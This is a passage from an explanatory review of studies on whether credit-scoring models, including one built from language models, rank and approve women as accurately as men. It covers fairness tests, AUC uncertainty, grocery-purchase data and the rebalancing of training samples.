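The experiment in *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) is less exposed to the coding error because the researchers assigned the gender themselves. They built a credit assessor from several language models and gave it 115 applications from the file, first as men's and then as women's, with everything else unchanged. It made 75 correct decisions (65.22 per cent) when the applicants were presented as men and 67 (58.26 per cent) when they were presented as women. Fourteen decisions changed, so 11 must have gone from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the stated gender had no systematic effect on accuracy, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

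Accuracy fell further, to 51.30 per cent, when Jajoo and colleagues removed gender altogether. They suspect indirect bias from inputs that correlate with gender. The system's answers may instead shift with almost any change to the application. Either way, the experiment tests how language models react to the word "female", and it can't show what happens when a lender trains a model on few women.

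### Testing six models for fairness

Hurlin and colleagues ran the most thorough statistical tests on these data. They trained six types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, first with recorded gender as an input and then without it. For each model, they tested whether decisions differed between people recorded as women and those recorded as men by more than chance would explain.

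Their main tool is a version of the chi-squared test, which compares the number of people in each category with the number expected if gender made no difference:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The default rates give a simple example. Since 30 per cent of all borrowers in the file defaulted, we would expect 93 defaulters among the 310 women, but there were 109. A chi-squared test, which compares the actual and expected numbers of women and men who defaulted or repaid, gives a value of 5.7. If default and recorded gender were unrelated, a value at least that high would arise by chance about 1.7 per cent of the time. Hurlin and colleagues treat any such probability, or p-value, below 5 per cent as evidence of unfairness.

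They applied six such tests to each model. The table shows how many of the six models failed each test. The last column is for an additional decision tree (a model made of if-then rules) that also did not use gender.

| What the test compares | Failed with gender | Failed without gender | Additional tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Failed |
| Approval rates among similar borrowers | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Failed |
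| False refusal and false approval rates together | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Failed |
| False refusal rates | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Failed |
| False approval rates | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Passed |
| Repayment rates among people with similar scores | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Passed |

Removing gender eliminated all but two of the failures across 36 tests. Both were for the neural network, whose approval rates still differed between people recorded as women and as men. With a 5 per cent threshold, we would expect about two failures by chance even if all the models were fair, but these two had p-values below 1 per cent, which is lower than most false alarms would produce.

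Passing a test on this data is weak evidence that a model treats women and men equally. The false refusal test compares 201 borrowers recorded as women with 499 recorded as men, all of whom repaid. If a model wrongly refused 10 per cent of the men, it would have to wrongly refuse more than 15 per cent of the women before the test detected a difference.

The additional tree came from a routine change to the limits on tree size. The original could have up to 20 levels of rules and as few as five borrowers at the end of a branch, while the new one had at most seven levels and at least 18 borrowers per branch. The new tree's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.89 for the original, and it failed four of the six tests. However, accuracy is a poor guide to which trees will fail. Another variant had almost the same AUC as the original but failed the approval test with a p-value of 0.4 per cent. A lender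 could choose either variant in good faith, so a pass for one version of a model is little evidence that the next version will pass.

### Finding the inputs responsible

To find out which inputs cause a model to fail the fairness test, Hurlin and colleagues give every applicant the same value for one input and rerun the test without changing the model or the other inputs. If the model passes with some value, they call that input a candidate variable. Fixing one input is meant to break any combination of inputs that jointly acts as a proxy for gender.

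Six of the additional tree's 14 inputs met this standard: loan length, loan purpose, credit history, savings, current account status, and whether the borrower had a telephone. Having a telephone had little correlation with either gender or default. Yet when the researchers treated every applicant as having no telephone, the p-value for approval rates rose from 2 to 52 per cent, while the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Removing an input and retraining was less reliable. When credit history, purpose or savings was removed, the new tree still failed, presumably because other inputs substituted for the missing one.

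The method identifies inputs that change a test's result, but it doesn't show why a model makes mistakes about women. Some of the changes equalise approval rates by approving almost everyone. If the tree treats every loan as lasting eight months, it approves 960 of the 1,000 applicants instead of 828 and passes the test easily, but its AUC drops to 0.72.

Hurlin and colleagues also tested all these models on the same 1,000 loans they had used for training, because splitting the file would have left too few women for some tests. This inflates the models' measured accuracy and can change the result of a fairness test, as the researchers show with a larger file of Taiwanese credit card customers. When they kept the test customers out of a tree's training data instead of training it on the whole file, its AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.73 and the p-value for equal approval rates rose from 7 to 64 per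 cent.

A repeat of the main analysis on the Taiwanese data used gender-blind models and a separate test set of 8,575 people. Two of the six models failed the test of approval rates, and one of those also failed the test of false refusals. Women were 60 per cent of the original 30,000 customers, so these results can't show what happens when the data include few women.

The German results depend on the old gender coding. The final version of the paper, published in *Management Science* in January 2026, cites Hofmann's original file but not Grömping's correction.

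### How uncertain is an AUC from 93 women?

Hurlin and colleagues report AUC only for all borrowers combined. Calculating it separately for borrowers recorded as women and as men would give a result too imprecise to be useful, even if every label were correct.

Researchers often keep 30 per cent of a dataset for testing. Here that is 300 loans, of which about 93 belong to recorded women, with 33 defaulters and 60 repayers. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUC in 1982. For an AUC of *A*, with *d* defaulters and *r* repayers, it is

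standard error = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*d* − 1)(*Q*<sub>1</sub> − *A*²) + (*r* − 1)(*Q*<sub>2</sub> − *A*²)] / (*d* × *r*)}

*Q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that two random defaulters both rank as riskier than one random repayer, and the formula approximates it as *A* / (2 − *A*). *Q*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that one random defaulter ranks as riskier than two random repayers, approximately 2*A*² / (1 + *A*). The formula includes these terms because the pairs that make up an AUC are not independent. The 93 women form 1,980 pairs, and one defaulter with an unusually low score affects 60 of them.

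If the AUC for women is 0.75, then *Q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.600 and *Q*<sub>2</sub> is 0.643. The standard error is √(6.13 / 1,980), or 0.056, and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, about 0.11. The true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64, which is poor, to 0.86, which is very good.

For men, with 57 defaulters and 150 repayers, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of 0.08. The margin for the difference between men and women is about 0.14, because it combines the uncertainty in both AUCs. An AUC of 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women in this test set would therefore not be good evidence that a model ranks women worse.

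Researchers can split the file into parts and test on each part in turn, using a model trained on the rest. All 310 recorded women then contribute to the result, and the margin of error for the difference shrinks to roughly 0.07. That margin accounts only for chance in who ends up in the test data. The real uncertainty is larger because a different training sample would have produced a different model.

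These estimates are more precise than they would be for ordinary customers because the data include an unusually large number of defaulters. If only six of the 93 women had defaulted, the margin for their AUC would be about 0.23. Even with this many defaulters, reducing the margin for the difference to 0.02 would take about 14,000 loans with the same mix of borrowers, which a large card issuer could easily supply.

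## A card issuer whose customers were 86 per cent men

Credit card records from Asia and Africa allow a better test than the German file because they cover 4,178 women who stated their own gender. Lee and Yang (2024), in *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, trained a model on these cardholders, 14 per cent of them women, and found that it ranked women by risk slightly less accurately than men. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and they did not test whether women's small share of the sample caused it. When they added supermarket purchases to the model's inputs, data on some products narrowed the gap and data on others widened it. Data from two other lenders with mostly male customers, a South American phone company and an Asian microloan platform, show no clear disadvantage for women, although the platform's figures don't measure ranking accuracy.

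### The gap with ordinary credit data

The card issuer belongs to a conglomerate that operates in several countries and owns a chain of large supermarkets. Lee, Yang and Anderson (2024) matched the same two kinds of records, taken from the country where the conglomerate has its headquarters, so the results probably describe a single national market. The conglomerate asks people for their gender when they join its membership programme. The issuer doesn't use the answer in credit decisions, but Lee and Yang could use it to check the model's accuracy for each sex.

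The sample consisted of the 30,005 customers who had stated their gender, held one of the issuer's cards and one supermarket loyalty card, and had bought something at the supermarket.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4,178 | 25,827 |
| Median monthly income | 6,673 dollars | 7,850 dollars |
| Median credit score | 720 | 728 |
| Defaulted | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| AUC of the model | 0.660 | 0.675 |

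Lee and Yang simulated an issuer that scores its customers after 15 months, using what it has learned by then to predict default in the next 15. The gender-blind model had five inputs: credit score, monthly income, employment status, occupation and number of dependents. They trained it with XGBoost, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They randomly assigned 70 per cent of customers to the training set and the other 30 per cent to the test set, keeping the share of defaulters the same in both. They repeated the process 1,500 times with new random splits and averaged the results.

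Because only 8.2 per cent of customers defaulted, Lee and Yang gave defaulters extra weight in training, which raises the predicted risks. The study reports AUC but not calibration, so it can't show whether the issuer would overestimate or underestimate women's risk.

The model's AUC is 2.3 per cent lower for women than for men. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model's improvement over guessing is about 9 per cent smaller for women.

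This gap may be due to chance, even though a standard significance test on the 1,500 repetitions gives a p-value below 0.1 per cent. Lee and Yang warn that the test can mislead because the repetitions reuse the same customers. Repeating the split averages out the effect of which customers land in the test set, but not the effect of which women were in the data to begin with. With about 405 defaults among the women, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a margin of error of about 0.033 for the difference between the sexes, twice the size of the gap. If the model ranked women and men equally well, about one sample in three would still show a gap at least this large.

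Lee and Yang suggest that the shortage of women in the training sample may explain at least part of the gap, but they did not try to isolate its effect. They trained every model on women and men together in their original proportions, and their additional checks varied the training method and the form of the supermarket inputs, but not the number of women.

Other explanations fit the result about as well. Women tend to have thinner credit files, as Lee and Yang note, so their credit scores may be less informative. The sample also includes only people the issuer had approved. If the issuer approved a narrower range of women than of men, the women would be harder to tell apart, and even a model trained only on women would have a lower AUC. A lack of women's records seems a less likely cause than it would be for a model with hundreds of inputs, because this model had only five and each training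 sample contained about 2,900 women. However, fewer than 300 of those women had defaulted.

### Adding groceries one category at a time

The supermarket sorts its products into 410 categories, such as mineral water, and divides those into 2,184 subcategories, such as flavoured mineral water. For each category, Lee and Yang added each customer's spending in its subcategories to the original five inputs and repeated the training and testing. The model for carbonated drinks, for example, had seven extra inputs, including spending on cola and on non-alcoholic beer. A real lender would probably use all the purchases together, but treating each category separately gave the researchers 410 cases to compare instead of one.

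About half the categories narrowed the gap in AUC between women and men, a quarter widened it, and a quarter made no significant difference. Three reversed it, so that the model ranked women more accurately than men. Frozen nuggets and breaded meats widened the gap most, by 70 per cent, to about 0.027. Chocolate confectionery came closest to eliminating it. Bar soap reversed it most, changing it by 142 per cent and putting women's AUC about 0.007 above men's.

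The percentages are large mainly because the original gap was so small. Even bar soap changed it by only 0.022. With 410 categories, a few will give extreme results by chance, so there is little reason to expect soap in particular to help women at another lender. The overall spread is more trustworthy than any one product's result. Lee and Yang found similar changes when they used logistic regression instead of XGBoost.

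The gap can narrow without better predictions for women if predictions for men get worse. Adding purchases raised women's AUC in 58 per cent of categories. In the rest, women's AUC fell, probably because weak signals added more noise than information. Where women's AUC rose, the gap narrowed 84 per cent of the time, which means women gained both in absolute terms and relative to men in about 200 categories. Where men's AUC rose, the gap narrowed only 45 per cent of the time.

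### Why some purchases help women and others don't

Lee and Yang attribute the differences between products to two properties of the data. One, which they call signal disparity, is that purchases reveal more about default for one sex than for the other. Suppose nearly all the men in a sample buy cigarettes, whether or not they repay their debts, but women who spend heavily on cigarettes are much more likely to default. Cigarette spending then helps to rank women by default risk but is almost useless for ranking men.

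A gender-blind model may lose some of that information, as the invented lender's model did with short credit files. It would then overestimate the risk of men who buy cigarettes and underestimate the risk of women who do.

The other property, class separability, is how well a customer's gender can be predicted from their purchases. Suppose all women and no men buy feminine hygiene products, and women who spend more on them are less likely to default. Any spending in this category identifies the customer as a woman, so even a gender-blind model can learn a rule that applies only to women. In this case, having a proxy for gender would make predictions for women more accurate.

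Both examples are hypothetical. In the real data, feminine hygiene products widened the gap, while canned meat, which predicted gender about as well, narrowed it. Rice, instant coffee, shampoo and imported food were also strong proxies for gender. A lender that removed only the obviously gendered products would leave many proxies in its model, including some that narrow the gap.

Members of a household may share a loyalty card, so some men's records probably include their wives' purchases. Lee and Yang are not very concerned about this because they compare categories with one another, and the same people share cards whatever they buy. But sharing could matter much more for some products than for others. A man whose card shows hygiene products may well live with a woman, and living with a woman might be related to his risk of default. If so, the category would improve predictions for men,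 which could be one reason it widened the gap.

To see how the two properties work together, Lee and Yang fitted an equation to the 410 categories:

change in gap = 0.0004 + 0.105*S* + 0.005*C* + 2.665*S* × *C*

*S*, the signal disparity, is the strongest correlation, in either direction, between men's spending in any one subcategory and default, minus the same measure for women. A negative *S* means that spending is more strongly linked to default among women. *C*, the class separability, is the increase in AUC when a model uses purchases to predict gender.

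If a category has an *S* of −0.02 and reveals nothing about gender, *C* is zero and the equation predicts that the gap will shrink by 0.0017. If *C* is 0.05, the predicted reduction more than doubles, to 0.0041. The coefficient on the multiplied term has a standard error of 0.707, so it is clearly different from zero by the usual test. A proxy for gender therefore tends to magnify whatever imbalance of information the data already contain, whether it favours women or men.

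The size of these effects is less certain than the equation suggests, because all 410 results come from the same 30,005 people. If the women in this sample who bought a lot of soap happened to default more often, that coincidence would both strengthen the soap signal for women and improve the model's measured accuracy for them. Lee and Yang's method also exaggerates signals more for women than for men. If purchases had nothing to do with default, chance alone would still produce an average correlation, ignoring its sign, of about 0.012 among the 4,178 women but only 0.005 among the 25,827 men. Choosing the strongest of several correlations increases both figures. The number of categories that reveal more about women and also narrow the gap is therefore probably lower than the 209 observed.

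In one of the additional analyses, categories with more female shoppers were more likely to narrow the gap. Each additional 1,000 women who bought from a category was associated with a gap about 0.002 smaller, roughly an eighth of the original. Women's share of the category's shoppers had no statistically significant effect. This fits the argument that a model needs enough women to learn a pattern and that their share matters less. But the analysis doesn't test this directly, because every model learned from about the same number of women. Categories that many women buy from may also differ from the others in many ways.

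A lender can limit the harm from data that work badly for women. Lee and Yang describe a practice in the United States called a second look, in which lenders use unconventional data only to approve people they would otherwise refuse. A woman could not be refused a loan because of her grocery data, even if those data made predictions worse.

### A phone company in South America

A model trained mostly on men doesn't always rank women less accurately than men. According to Lee and Yang, *The Potential of Digital Credit to Bank the Poor* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2018) reports an AUC of about 0.600 for women and 0.580 for men, using only credit bureau records from a middle-income South American country.

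Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, describe the data more fully. A phone company invited some of its prepaid customers to switch to a monthly bill, which gave each about 30 dollars of credit a month. The sample is the 7,068 people who accepted, 39 per cent of them women. The company counted customers as defaulters once payment was 15 days overdue, and 11 per cent defaulted.

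Selective labels are less of a problem here than at the card issuer. The company wanted to learn which kinds of customers would pay, so it invited people with good credit records, bad ones and none. But it required them to use their phones enough, and the data don't cover those who declined the offer.

The result in women's favour is no more reliable than Lee and Yang's result in men's favour. If women and men defaulted at the same rate, the difference between their AUCs would have a margin of error of about 0.045 in a sample this size, more than twice the 0.020 gap. The credit bureau records also predicted risk poorly for everyone. Only 16 per cent of customers had three or more organisations currently reporting on them. In the later results for the whole sample, bureau records gave an AUC of 0.565 with logistic regression and 0.516 with a method that combines many decision trees, a larger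 difference than the one between women and men.

Björkegren and Grissen mainly wanted to know whether phone use could predict default better. They turned records of calls and texts into about 5,500 inputs, such as how regularly a person's calls followed a weekly pattern. The AUC rose to between 0.71 and 0.76, but fell to between 0.60 and 0.63 when they trained the same methods on earlier customers and tested them on later ones. They saw no wide differences in accuracy between women and men, but cautioned that the uncertainty for each group could be large. At this company, better inputs improved accuracy far more than closing the gap between the sexes could have.

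The model did relatively better for women in this sample, where they made up 39 per cent, than in the card issuer's, where they made up 14 per cent. This is consistent with women's share of the sample affecting predictions, but neither lender's gap between women and men is clearly different from zero. The lenders also differ in country, type of credit, inputs and definition of default.

### A microloan platform that favoured women

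Lee and Yang say the ideal way to learn about people whom lenders exclude would be an experiment that extends credit at random. An Asian microloan platform came close to this when it approved every applicant for a month. In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2021), Hu, Huang and colleagues used that month to study decisions by the platform's staff and by a model trained on loans the staff had approved.

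The platform lent about 450 dollars at a time, for one to eight months, and counted a loan as in default once it was 90 days overdue. Between January 2015 and September 2017 it received 311,200 applications and approved 44 per cent of them. Women were 18 or 19 per cent of applicants but 23 per cent of the people approved on their first application (11,797 of 51,019). This implies that staff approved roughly 46 per cent of women's first applications and 34 per cent of men's. Men outnumbered women in the data because more men applied, and the staff's decisions reduced the imbalance. *Mindsets and Management* (2025) cites a review of three studies of digital lenders that also found men more likely to apply for loans.

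Women on the platform defaulted less often than men, but the staff seem to have favoured women more than this difference justified. Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the staff's decisions and found two kinds of bias. The staff expected men to be worse borrowers than women with the same income, education and housing. They also held men to a higher standard than women they thought equally likely to repay. In simulations, removing both biases raised the platform's profit by 6 per cent.

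Hu and colleagues then trained an XGBoost model on the approved loans and tested it on part of the month in which everyone received credit. Because the platform had repayment records for all those applicants, the researchers could count false refusals directly. Under the simulated staff decisions, the false refusal rate was 9.7 percentage points lower for women than for men. With XGBoost, the gap was 7.5 points and profit was 11 per cent higher. Among repeat borrowers, whose past repayments the model could use, the gap was only 2.1 points.

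The staff's favouritism towards women explains part of the model's favouritism. When Hu and colleagues trained XGBoost on the loans that unbiased staff would have approved, women's advantage fell from 7.5 to 5.6 points. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal would have the opposite effect, but it requires staff to act on information that isn't in the records, and the simulated staff had no such information. Some of the training outcomes were estimates. For applicants whom the real staff had refused, the researchers used the repayment results of similar people from the month without refusals.

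At this lender, a training sample with few women did not lead the model to refuse a larger share of women who would have repaid than of men who would have. Hu and colleagues do not report AUC or calibration by gender, so it is unclear whether the model predicted women's risk as accurately as men's. Because women defaulted less often, the model could have overestimated their risk and still refused a smaller share of the women who would have repaid than of the men.

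## Two tests of rebalancing the training sample

If a model predicts poorly for women because they are a small part of its training sample, making women and men count equally in training should help. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried this kind of correction for minority and low-income US mortgage applicants, rather than for women, and found that it made almost no difference to how well a model ranked people by risk. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, compared women with men and found that rebalancing made simulated lending decisions less unequal. Both findings can be right, because predictions for a group can shift up or down without changing how the model ranks the group's members.

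### Credit scores for minority and low-income Americans

Blattner and Nelson linked TransUnion credit reports on about 50 million Americans to property records and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from people's names and addresses, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. They report no results for women and use gender only to check how well they had inferred income and race. The study is relevant by analogy because minority applicants made up a small part of the training sample, as women do at many lenders.

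To get around the selective labels problem, the researchers checked whether each applicant, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. Refused applicants had no mortgage to repay, but about 91 per cent of them had some credit product. Among applicants with any such product, 36 per cent of those refused and 9.5 per cent of those approved fell that far behind, so a study of approved applicants alone would have missed most of the defaults.

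Defaulting on another loan is an imperfect proxy for falling behind on a mortgage. Among approved applicants, 42 per cent of those who defaulted on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, and only 35 per cent of those who fell behind on their mortgage had defaulted on another loan.

VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, ranked minority and low-income applicants less accurately than others. Its AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7 per cent lower than the 0.863 for other applicants. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, 9 per cent lower than the 0.868 for those with higher incomes. The first gap is about four times as large as the one Lee and Yang found between women and men at the Asian card issuer, and the second is about five times as large. With millions of applicants, these gaps are not due to chance.

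### Majority bias and data bias

Blattner and Nelson use "majority bias" to mean that a model fits a small group less well because the group supplies fewer training records. This compounds what they call "aggregation bias", which arises when one model is used for two groups whose inputs relate to default in different ways. "Data bias" means that the records are less predictive of default in one group than in the other.

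If majority bias causes the gap in AUC, weighting the two groups equally should narrow it. If aggregation bias causes it, training a separate model for each group should help. If data bias causes it, neither will narrow it much.

To find out, the researchers trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants. About 84,000 (22.9 per cent) were minority applicants, and about 103,000 (28.3 per cent) were low-income applicants. The models did not use existing credit scores as inputs. The table shows the AUCs for XGBoost, which had 219 inputs from people's credit reports.

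| Training method | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| Pooled model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |

Neither correction raised the AUC for minority or low-income applicants. Where the gap narrowed, predictions for the better-served group were slightly worse than before. Results were similar for logistic regression with 35 inputs and for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

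The test was large enough to detect a useful improvement. It covered about 175,000 applicants, including 38,749 minority applicants, and the margin of error for the gap in AUC between groups is less than 0.01 by the Hanley-McNeil formula. Changing the inputs and the type of model had a much larger effect than reweighting. On the same test data, VantageScore alone had an AUC of 0.774 for minority applicants, 0.066 lower than XGBoost. But XGBoost also improved predictions for everyone else, so the gap between groups shrank only from 0.055 to 0.047.

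### Why reweighting made so little difference

One reason is that the sample already contained enough minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson trained a model for non-minority applicants on a sample cut to the size of the minority one, and its AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.884. Because this cut made so little difference, a shortage of records is unlikely to explain why the AUC for minority applicants is 0.047 lower.

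The inputs also seem to affect predictions in much the same way for men and women. The researchers used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input raises or lowers a person's predicted risk. In the models trained separately on each group, the most important inputs were similar, such as the share of accounts that had ever been overdue and the average credit card limit, and they moved predictions in the same direction for both. A model can therefore apply what it learns about late payments from one group to the other.

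Blattner and Nelson doubt another possible explanation for the null result, that a flexible model inferred each applicant's group from the other inputs and so had already learned separate rules for each group. XGBoost identified minority applicants better than logistic regression did (an AUC of 0.727 compared with 0.661), yet logistic regression had a similar gap and gained no more from separate models.

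### What the credit files explained

Differences in credit files explained the gap in accuracy much better than group size did. VantageScore's AUC rose from 0.72 for people with one or two accounts to 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. The AUC was 0.82 for people with no past default and 0.72 for those who had once been at least 90 days overdue. In both comparisons, minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to be in the group with the lower AUC.

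To estimate how much this mattered, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types, based on thickness, past defaults and whether a thick file included a mortgage. They counted a file as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. They calculated how large the gap would be if the score worked equally well for both groups within each type, so that only the mix of files differed. The mix accounted for 46 per cent of the gap for minority applicants (0.025 of 0.054) and 53 per cent of the gap for low-income applicants. These figures are approximate, because the AUC for a whole group is not the average of the AUCs for its parts.

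Thin files were only part of the difference. By this definition, 43 per cent of minority applicants and 30 per cent of others had a thin file. Almost all of that gap came from thin files with a serious default, which 24 per cent of minority applicants and 11 per cent of others had. Thin files without any past default were about equally common in both groups.

The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. For thin files with no default, the AUC was 0.752 for minority applicants and 0.827 for others. For thick files with a serious default but no mortgage, the figures were 0.705 and 0.709. The score was therefore particularly poor at predicting a minority applicant's first default. Blattner and Nelson thought missing payday loan records might be responsible, but adding them did not narrow the gap. They suggest that less stable incomes may make first defaults harder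 to predict.

In a simulation of competing mortgage lenders, the researchers made credit scores as precise for minority applicants as for others. The minority approval rate rose from 37 to 45 per cent, closing about half the gap with the 54.5 per cent rate for others. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 percentage points. The estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that lenders know how reliable the score is for each group.

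### How far the result applies to women

The mortgage study is good evidence that a group can make up less than a quarter of a training sample without being ranked less accurately for that reason. But its training data included about 84,000 minority applicants, while Lee and Yang's models were trained on about 2,900 women, fewer than 300 of whom had defaulted. A shortage of women's records could still make rankings of women less accurate at a lender with a sample that small, especially if its model has hundreds of inputs.

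The explanation based on credit files may not apply to women either. Serious past defaults were one of the main differences between the groups' files, but women don't consistently default more than men. They defaulted less often on the Asian microloan platform and more often at the card issuer. Finding out whether women's files are less informative at a particular lender requires examining that lender's files.

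The study also can't show whether reweighting corrects the level of predicted risk, which AUC doesn't measure. Blattner and Nelson also reported the average squared error, which was 0.124 for minority applicants both before and after they reweighted the XGBoost model, but modest errors in level barely affect this figure. Suppose a model overestimated everyone's risk by two percentage points, which could decide whether an applicant near the cut-off gets a loan. Correcting it would reduce the squared error by only 0.02², or 0.0004, too little to show up reliably when figures are rounded to three decimal places.

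### Rebalancing women and men at a fintech lender

Kelley and colleagues trained models to predict default using public data on non-mortgage consumer loans from Home Credit, a lender that operates in several countries. They then simulated which applicants a lender would approve under three kinds of law. According to Smith School of Business' *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022), one lets lenders collect gender and use it in the model, another lets them collect it but not use it to decide on individual loans, and the third forbids both collecting and using it.

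Women's share of the sample is unclear. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, the lead author describes women as the minority in this setting and as more creditworthy than men. Her co-author Anton Ovchinnikov, in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, says about 80 per cent of past borrowers worldwide are men. That share is much higher than the World Bank and IMF figures imply, and he doesn't say it describes the Home Credit sample.

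Home Credit's best-known public file, which the company released in 2018 for a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, covers about 307,000 loans, and about two-thirds of the borrowers are women. Balancing that file would reduce women's influence on the model. But Ovchinnikov describes the correction as adding women or removing men, so if the researchers started from this file, they probably trained on a selection with fewer women. That would be a reasonable way to test the effect of an imbalance, but the researchers would have created the imbalance rather than found it in the lender's data.

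### How the study measured discrimination

The study's main measure compares the share of approved women who repay with the share of approved men who do. If 95% of the women and 92% of the men repay, the gap is three percentage points. A gap in this direction suggests that the lender holds women to a higher standard, rejecting some women who are less risky than the riskiest men it approves.

The measure can also show a gap when the model has made no mistakes. Suppose the cut-off is 15 per cent, and most approved women have a true risk of 4 per cent while most approved men have one of 8 per cent. Approved women will repay more often even if the model predicts every risk correctly and the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone. So the measure is useful for comparing versions of a model on the same applicants, but it doesn't directly show how accurate the model is for women.

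Removing gender from the model increased discrimination "by nearly 2.8 times" and cut profit by about 0.25 per cent, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The article doesn't give the size of the original gap. An increase from 0.5 to 1.4 points would matter much less to women than an increase from 5 to 14 points.

Ovchinnikov explains the effect with an example much like the invented lender's short files. In it, women with three years of work experience are safe enough for a loan, but men with the same experience are not. If most past borrowers with three years' experience were men, a lender using a gender-blind model refuses the women too.

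A modern lending model has hundreds of possible inputs, and its builders use software to create new ones, choose among them and adjust the model's settings. Removing gender affects more than one input's weight, because these steps can produce a different model without it. Smith School of Business reports that machine-learning models were nevertheless more accurate, more profitable and less discriminatory than traditional statistical ones under all three kinds of law. This fits Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that flexible models can partly make up for a missing characteristic.

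### Adding women, removing men and guessing gender

Kelley and colleagues tested three corrections for lenders that are allowed to collect gender but not to use it in decisions. Two of these are down-sampling, which removes men's records from the training sample, and up-sampling, which adds women's records, usually by duplicating existing ones. With 8,000 men and 2,000 women, a lender could balance the sample by dropping 6,000 men or by counting each woman four times. Down-sampling would leave only 4,000 records, so predictions would depend more on which men happened to remain. Up-sampling keeps all the data but gives more influence to any unusual record among the women's.

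The third correction, gender-aware tuning, doesn't change the training sample. The builders use gender when they choose the model's settings, such as how many inputs it should have, but not when they estimate how each input affects risk. The final model doesn't take an applicant's gender as an input.

All three corrections reduced discrimination, with different trade-offs in predictive accuracy and profit. Ovchinnikov gives no separate figures for them, but says rebalancing has a downside and that tuning reduced profit only slightly. In his example, the rebalanced model approves everyone with three years of experience. This helps the women, but the lender also approves men who are too risky to be profitable, as the invented lender did after rebalancing.

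A fourth approach worked better. The researchers trained a second model to guess each applicant's gender from the other inputs, with up to 91 per cent accuracy, and gave the guess to the lending model. Adding the guess reduced discrimination by almost 70 per cent and raised profit by 0.15 per cent. If both changes are relative to the model without gender, the guess removed all of the extra discrimination caused by leaving gender out and recovered about three-fifths of the lost profit. To train the second model, a lender would still need data from somewhere that allows it to collect gender, and a law against using gender might also cover a guess at it.

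The 91 per cent figure depends on the mix of men and women among applicants. If 80 per cent were men, guessing that every applicant was a man would be right 80 per cent of the time. Even so, the other inputs evidently carried information about gender that the gender-blind lending model did not fully use. A model trained to predict default learns to distinguish women from men only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions for the sample as a whole.

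The results support the idea that women's share of the sample affects a gender-blind model's decisions, because changing the balance changed the outcome for women. They also suggest that women's share matters much less if the model can use gender.

### Why better decisions need not mean better ranking

The two studies could have found different results even at the same lender. Suppose the lender rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above 15 per cent, and a gender-blind model predicts a 16 per cent risk for half the women and a 10 per cent risk for the other half. Rebalancing lowers these predictions to 13 and 8 per cent. The model still ranks the women in the same order, so their AUC doesn't change, but the lender now approves all of them instead of half.

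We would expect this if each input worked the same way for women and men but women were somewhat safer at every level of it. More experience would make both sexes safer, and a model trained mostly on men would rank women about as well as one trained on women alone, but it would overestimate their risk. Blattner and Nelson's method would then show almost no benefit from reweighting, while Kelley and colleagues' method could show a large one. Neither study reports calibration before and after rebalancing, so they don't show whether the changed decisions came from more accurate estimates of women's risk.

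For women, the closest equivalent to the mortgage test would be to rebalance a real lender's sample containing few women and report AUC and calibration for each sex. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2018), in *Gender discrimination in algorithmic decision-making*, planned a similar test with a European bank's car loans, a quarter of which went to women. They tried both over- and under-sampling, but their conference abstract gives no results for either.

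*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) shows that reweighting can also shift errors from one group to the other. It tests six types of model, varying the groups' sizes and how often the outcome occurs in each. Overall accuracy always changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but reweighting generally reduced missed positive cases in the group where the outcome was less common and increased them in the group where it was more common.

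If the outcome is repayment, a missed positive case means refusing someone who would have repaid. Women would be the disadvantaged group where they are a minority of borrowers but repay more often than men. In that situation, reweighting changed a decision tree's gap between the groups from 0.3 points to 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing helped women, but the effect may depend on the method, because "reweighting" covers several. If women are safer borrowers than men, counting all women's records more heavily makes a gender-blind model predict lower risks. Some methods also weight repayers and defaulters so that both sexes appear to default equally often. If women are safer, this gives extra weight to the women who defaulted and can make women look riskier than they are. A lender therefore needs to specify which method it uses and check false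 refusals for each sex afterwards, because overall accuracy may hardly change.

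## A Mexican card lender and a Dominican bank: separate models for women and men

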